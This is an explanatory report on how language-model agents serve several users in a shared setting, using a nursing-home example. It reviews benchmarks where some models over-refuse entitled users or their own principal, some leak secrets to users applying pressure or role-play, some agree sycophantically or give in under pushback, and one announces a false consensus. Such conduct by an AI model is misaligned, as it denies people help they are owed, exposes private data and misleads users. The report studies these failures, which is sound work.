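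Curtailment can still eliminate a norm entirely. In one of Joyce's examples, a worker has to focus on work from nine to five and take a lunch break from twelve to one. If the lunch norm has priority, the work norm gets an exception for that hour, but if the work norm has priority, the worker gets no lunch break. Giving priority to the more specific norm avoids this, but giving it to the employer's norm might not.

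Joyce tested the norm-dropping versions on random graphs with 16 norms, without human participants. He did not run experiments on the versions with curtailment, which look the most useful for a shared home. Their running time grows with the cube of the number of norms, provided the colouring is fast. The running time of Kasenberg and Scheutz's method grows exponentially with the number of norms, so it suits short lists of norms.

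The curtailed norms are easier to explain to residents, but under them Omar waits as long as Ruth keeps talking. A home could use them as standing rules and add a time limit where waiting might do harm. Either way, somebody has to set the priorities, and residents who accepted each norm separately have not said which should give way. It would be better to ask them about the conflict than about weights, with a question such as "If you're on the phone when Omar's tablets are due, how long may he wait?" If they agree on five minutes, the robot has a limit it can follow, and the home knows that they mind a minute's interruption about as much as a five-minute delay.

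## Language models that serve or mediate between several users

A robot built on a language model could ask Ruth how long Omar may wait for his tablets, and interpret an answer like "five minutes, unless he looks worried". It could then talk to Omar, compare their answers and suggest a compromise, without anyone writing a list of norms first. But developers train chat models to help one person at a time, so it isn't obvious that these models can serve everyone in a common room.

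### Why a chat model expects one user

*Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs* (Seymour and Rader, 2024) criticizes conversational interfaces for assuming one user, one account and one device. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to language models' message format and training.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the assistant role is for the model's replies, and a single user role is for whatever people type. If two people, Ruth and Omar, make requests in the same chat, the software has to put both requests into one user message with their names in front. The model receives the names as ordinary text, so Ruth could sign a request with Omar's name unless the software checks who is speaking.

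Training makes the same assumption. The model first learns to imitate one good reply to each conversation. Developers then usually collect people's comparisons of two replies and fit a reward model *r*, which gives each reply a single number. They choose *r* to maximise the average of

log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

Here *x* is the conversation, *y*⁺ the reply a rater preferred and *y*⁻ the other reply. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with *σ* as its logistic formula, but with all raters' answers pooled. If 60% of raters prefer a gentle refusal and 40% a blunt one, the difference in reward is 0.41. It would be the same if one person had wavered between the two in those proportions, so it doesn't reveal that the raters form two groups with firm preferences.

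### An objective for several principals

Yang and colleagues treat each user as a principal, meaning someone whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. They write the agent's task as

maximise Σᵢ *wᵢ* × *Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

The action *a* can be a reply, a command to a device or a decision to disclose something. *Uᵢ* measures how well it serves user *i*, given her private information *Cᵢ* and her level of authority *pᵢ*, and *wᵢ* is her priority weight. *F* is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ and a policy Π. The policy strictly forbids the agent from satisfying a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, or revealing private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

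The objective is the same weighted sum used to score norms, except that it adds up scores for people instead of values. Hard limits are still needed because the total can be positive even when an action is bad for one person. Suppose the robot could tell Ruth and Omar why Lena saw the doctor. If this is worth 0.8 to Ruth, 0.5 to Omar and −1 to Lena, and all three have a weight of 1, the total is 0.3, so under the objective alone the robot should tell them. A rule that only Lena's nurse may be told the reason for the visit removes this action from *F* before the robot computes the total.

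The formula doesn't say where the weights come from. Yang and colleagues assume that someone outside the system supplies them.

### How well current models follow a given policy

To test this, Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office situations, and ran 26 models on three tasks:

- In the instruction task, between 2 and 10 users make requests that may conflict, and each user has a numbered level of authority. The researchers score which requests the model accepts and, separately, whether it carries out instructions correctly.
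- In the access task, the model guards a secret such as a salary database. It has a list of authorised users, and others try to get the secret by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role.
- In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the 216 scenarios, people reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

These are the results for four of the strongest models, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

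| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Keeping the secret | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaks the secret, but it also withholds it from about 40% of the people entitled to know it. Claude-Sonnet-5 is more helpful but leaks more. Its privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. That decline is worrying for a robot that will talk to the same residents for months.

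When users' requests conflict, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying them out falls from 94.2 to 86.8. Yang and colleagues attribute such drops to the conflict, but their control experiments suggest that the requests in the conflict scenarios were also harder. They gave four other models the same requests one at a time, with no other user present. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 87.3 on requests from the harmonious scenarios and 66.5 on the top-ranked users' requests from the conflict scenarios. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a gap of 9 points when requests came singly and 11 when they came together. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed no gap when requests came singly, so conflict does seem to have caused its drop.

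The evidence from the meeting task is clearer. GLM-5.3, the best model, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. When a single organiser answered for everyone from the same calendars, the success rates of the four models tested rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The scheduling problem was unchanged, so keeping track of separate people seems to be the main difficulty. The absolute success rates depend on the simulated participants, and fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. In one failure, the much older Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said that he couldn't come. The equivalent in the nursing home would be announcing a consensus on a norm that Omar had explicitly rejected.

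Even a perfect score would be little evidence of fairness, because Yang and colleagues fix the users' weights in advance. In the instruction task, the prompt includes the rule that higher authority wins. The access task provides a list of names, and the meeting task counts all required participants equally. The researchers note that they therefore test compliance with explicit policies and leave general preference aggregation to future work. A high score shows that a model can put one user before another when told to, but not that it can find out what either of them wants or work out who should come first.

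They also warn against reading the hierarchy as a recommendation, since ranking people by seniority could reinforce existing inequalities. Models may also favor senior people without being told to. When the prompt explicitly gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, while three other models were unaffected. A robot with the same bias might follow a manager's preferences over a resident's about the resident's own bedroom.

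### Enforcing the policy outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, argue that ordinary software should enforce authority and access, because a language model may always be talked round. Their system wraps a language model in four modules:

1. The Gatekeeper looks up what each user may see, before the model generates anything.
2. The Mediator writes a plan for each user, for example to grant a request or to refuse it and offer other help.
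3. A separate Worker answers each user. It never sees other users' conversations, so an attacker cannot slip instructions into them.
4. The ComplianceChecker searches each reply for protected strings and replaces a leaking reply with a standard refusal. In the instruction task, it tells the model which requirements a reply has missed and asks for another attempt.

The Mediator doesn't negotiate, because it is instructed not to change any user's priority and users with the highest authority always get what they want.

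Fan and colleagues tested Harness-MU with four models on the instruction and access tasks of Muses-Bench, using simulated users. They left out the hardest task, meetings. Privacy reached 100% for all four models, and the share of authorised requests served rose by 28 to 39 percentage points. Accuracy on instructions improved most for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the four, rising from 42% to 91% in scenarios without conflict.

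The perfect privacy score overstates how well the system protects secrets, because the filter removes the same strings that the score counts. If the secret is the name of Lena's sleeping pill, a reply that mentions "the little white one her doctor gives her for insomnia" would get through the filter and still count as private. Before filtering, the replies from DeepSeek's model had a privacy score of 0.932, compared with 0.926 for the model on its own, so separate Workers did almost nothing to prevent leaks. They probably did help with authorised requests, since the filter added nothing there. The instruction task has a similar overlap, because the same checks are used to repair and grade the answers, but the overlap accounts for only about 8 of GPT-4.1-nano's 49 points.

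For a home, the more serious gap is that Harness-MU's objective requires it to satisfy every core goal of the users with the highest authority. If all residents have equal authority, it must satisfy everyone's core goals. When Ruth's is music at eight and Omar's is silence at eight, no action is permitted, and the objective doesn't specify how to resolve the conflict. The system needs a policy agreed in advance. Consensus norms, or norms from an aggregation rule, could provide one, and Harness-MU would then be a sensible place to enforce them.

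### Serving everyone, or one person among others

An agent that speaks for Lena in a dispute over a photo has a different job from the robot that everyone shares. The agent should represent her wishes to the other residents without revealing her reasons. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies this kind of loyalty, in which an agent speaks to other people for one principal.

One of Li and Shi's examples is an agent that sells a used car. The owner asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent fails if it names her minimum, hints that she is in a hurry or gives in to an ultimatum. It also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes. Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 such situations, with another language model as the other party. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini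 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in more than half, mostly because they refused requests from the person they represented.

A system prompt with seven rules of loyalty helped some models and made the over-cautious ones worse. The prompt tells the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials and urgency are bargaining tactics. That may be reasonable for Lena's agent, but a shared robot that treated Omar this way whenever Ruth spoke first would be useless to him. The prompt also led agents to mistake their principal for the adversary in 9 of 12 test cases. Labeling each message as from the principal or a third party reduced these errors to 3. A shared robot couldn't use such a simple label, because Lena is the principal for her own medical data and a third party for Omar's.

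Li and Shi found no method that kept both leaks and needless refusals low, and they believe this is a structural limit. That conclusion seems premature, because on Muses-Bench GLM-5.3 kept the secret and served authorised users more than 90% of the time. Its task was easier, since it had an explicit list of who could know what, but the result suggests that a clear policy can remove much of the trade-off between leaks and needless refusals.

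### How the Habermas Machine looks for common ground

Besides following policies, a language model can help people agree on one, partly because it can suggest options that nobody has listed, which procedures for choosing among existing norms cannot do. In Seymour and Rader's hypothetical scenario, four friends disagree about who may see a photo. The assistant proposes showing the full photo to their mutual friends, and a version with one person cropped out to each one's individual friends and to the colleagues of one of them.

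The best-known experiment on mediation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It used a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model far behind today's, so the results are now history. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), explains the procedure, which works like this:

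1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winner.
5. Participants write critiques of the statement, and the system uses them to produce a revised one.

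Suppose the residents write about evening music and the system produces three candidates. The table uses the Borda count as the voting rule.

| Candidate statement | Ruth (predicted) | Omar (predicted) | Lena (predicted) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No music after eight | Third | First | Second | 3 |
| Soft music until nine, unless someone objects | Second | Second | First | 4 |
| Music on request all evening | First | Third | Third | 2 |

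The second statement wins. Lena then writes that she doesn't want to be the one who has to object, and the revised statement is "soft music until nine, except on two quiet evenings a week".

Nobody has voted on the candidates, so the result depends on the predictions. If Lena would really rank silence first, the first statement should have won 4 points to 3. She has a chance to correct a wrong prediction by writing a critique, if she is willing to.

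In the 2024 experiments, which had 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a figure of just over 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. The system also worked critics' objections into the revised statements and did not simply side with the majority.

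Groups were less divided after mediation, but people who only shared their opinions with each other did not move closer together. Hearing other views therefore doesn't explain the change by itself. The result doesn't show why mediation reduced division. A good statement may have helped people see what they had in common, or a fluent one may have persuaded them.

There is little other evidence to weigh against this. The 2026 essay itself describes empirical work on language models in deliberation as relatively scarce. Most of the criticism concerns the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández objected the same year that the choice of target, training data and voting method already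 reflects a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that deliberation depends on.

These objections matter in practice in a nursing home, where residents have to go on living together. Seeking statements that residents will endorse also favors vague ones. Ruth and Omar would both sign "we want evenings that are sociable but restful", which has no precondition, action or operator. The robot could test a statement by asking each resident separately what it should do at half past eight on Tuesday. If their answers differ, they have not agreed on a norm, even though they endorsed the same statement.

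Mediation also takes effort, since participants have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce this effort by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Each representative would need the loyalty that Li and Shi tested and an accurate understanding of its user's views.

### The case for showing disagreement

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants already produce too much agreement. Training on people's preferences tends to make models sycophantic, meaning they side with whoever is talking to them. Ruth tells the robot that everybody likes a bit of music after dinner, and it agrees. An hour later Omar tells it that nobody does, and it agrees with him too, so each resident has heard only their own view from the robot.

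Vishwarupe and colleagues want an assistant to do three things. Scoping means making clear that a view is one of several. Signalling means pointing out a conflict with other reasonable views or with the evidence. Repair means changing position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user insists. They combine these in the Pluralistic Repair Score:

PRS = (1 / |*T*|) × Σₜ *Sₜ* × *Gₜ* × *Rₜ*

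*T* is the set of replies to a user who pushes back without offering new evidence. *Sₜ* is 1 if the reply scopes, *Gₜ* is 1 if it signals, and each is 0 otherwise. *Rₜ* is 1 if the model changes its position for a good reason or holds firm with an explanation, 0.5 in mixed cases, and 0 if it just gives in. The formula multiplies the three values, so a reply scores 0 if any of them is 0.

The researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim and then insists on it. They ran all 198 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o. Three outside annotators coded the replies.

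| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moves towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that had a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average PRS | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The first row is striking, but the scores call for caution. Only 11.6% of Sonnet's second replies scoped, and a reply that doesn't scope scores 0. Unless Vishwarupe and colleagues left some conversations out, the average should therefore be at most 0.116, but they report 0.21. They also call their figures for well-reasoned changes upper bounds, but their annotators counted ambiguous cases as giving in, which would make those figures too low. The researchers describe the study as illustrative and acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason.

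Every conversation had a single user, so the study doesn't show what an assistant does when Ruth and Omar are both in the room. But it suggests that if a robot agrees with Ruth while eliciting her norm preferences, it may strengthen a view she held only loosely and then record it as her preference.

Showing users that they disagree can also reveal who holds which view, as ELVIRA's explanations of photo conflicts could. If the robot tells Ruth only that someone else wants quiet after dinner, she can't identify the person among forty residents, but among three she will work out that it was Omar. The robot should ask each person what it may pass on before it reports any objection.

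The two approaches are easier to combine than their supporters make them sound, because a mediator doesn't have to produce just one statement. *Habermolt* describes Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements and so maps where they disagree. The paper also cites work on choosing several statements that represent a population in proportion. The home still needs one norm for eight o'clock, but it could also record who would have preferred something else. If Omar's objections accumulate over a month, the residents have a reason to reconsider the norm.

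### What today's assistants can do and what they lack

Current models are much better at the conversational parts of this work than at keeping people apart or deciding between them.

| Part of the work | What models can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting norm preferences | Interview people in ordinary language and follow up unclear answers | Tests of whether users later accept the norms that models infer |
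| Keeping users separate | Read names written into the text | Verified identities, and a separate memory with its own permissions for each person |
| Following a priority that someone has set | Usually choose the right requests, though they also leak secrets or refuse too much | Reliability over months of use |
| Setting the priority | Suggest one if asked | Weights that users have agreed to, and a stated aggregation rule |
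| Finding common ground | Draft statements that many people endorse | Evidence that the result works as a norm in a shared home |
| Showing disagreement | Describe opposing views | Firmness when the user pushes back |

Setting the priority is the easiest step to overlook, because a chat model will do it without being asked. If the manager types in three residents' wishes and asks what would be fair, she will get a sensible-sounding answer. That answer relies on some aggregation rule that no one chose or can inspect. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively, which would put Lena at a disadvantage.

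The manager can easily check for this by swapping the residents' names, changing the order of their requests, and rewriting a timid request in a confident tone. If the recommendation changes, the model is responding to something other than what the residents want. She could instead have the model collect and summarise their wishes, then choose between them using a rule that the residents have seen.
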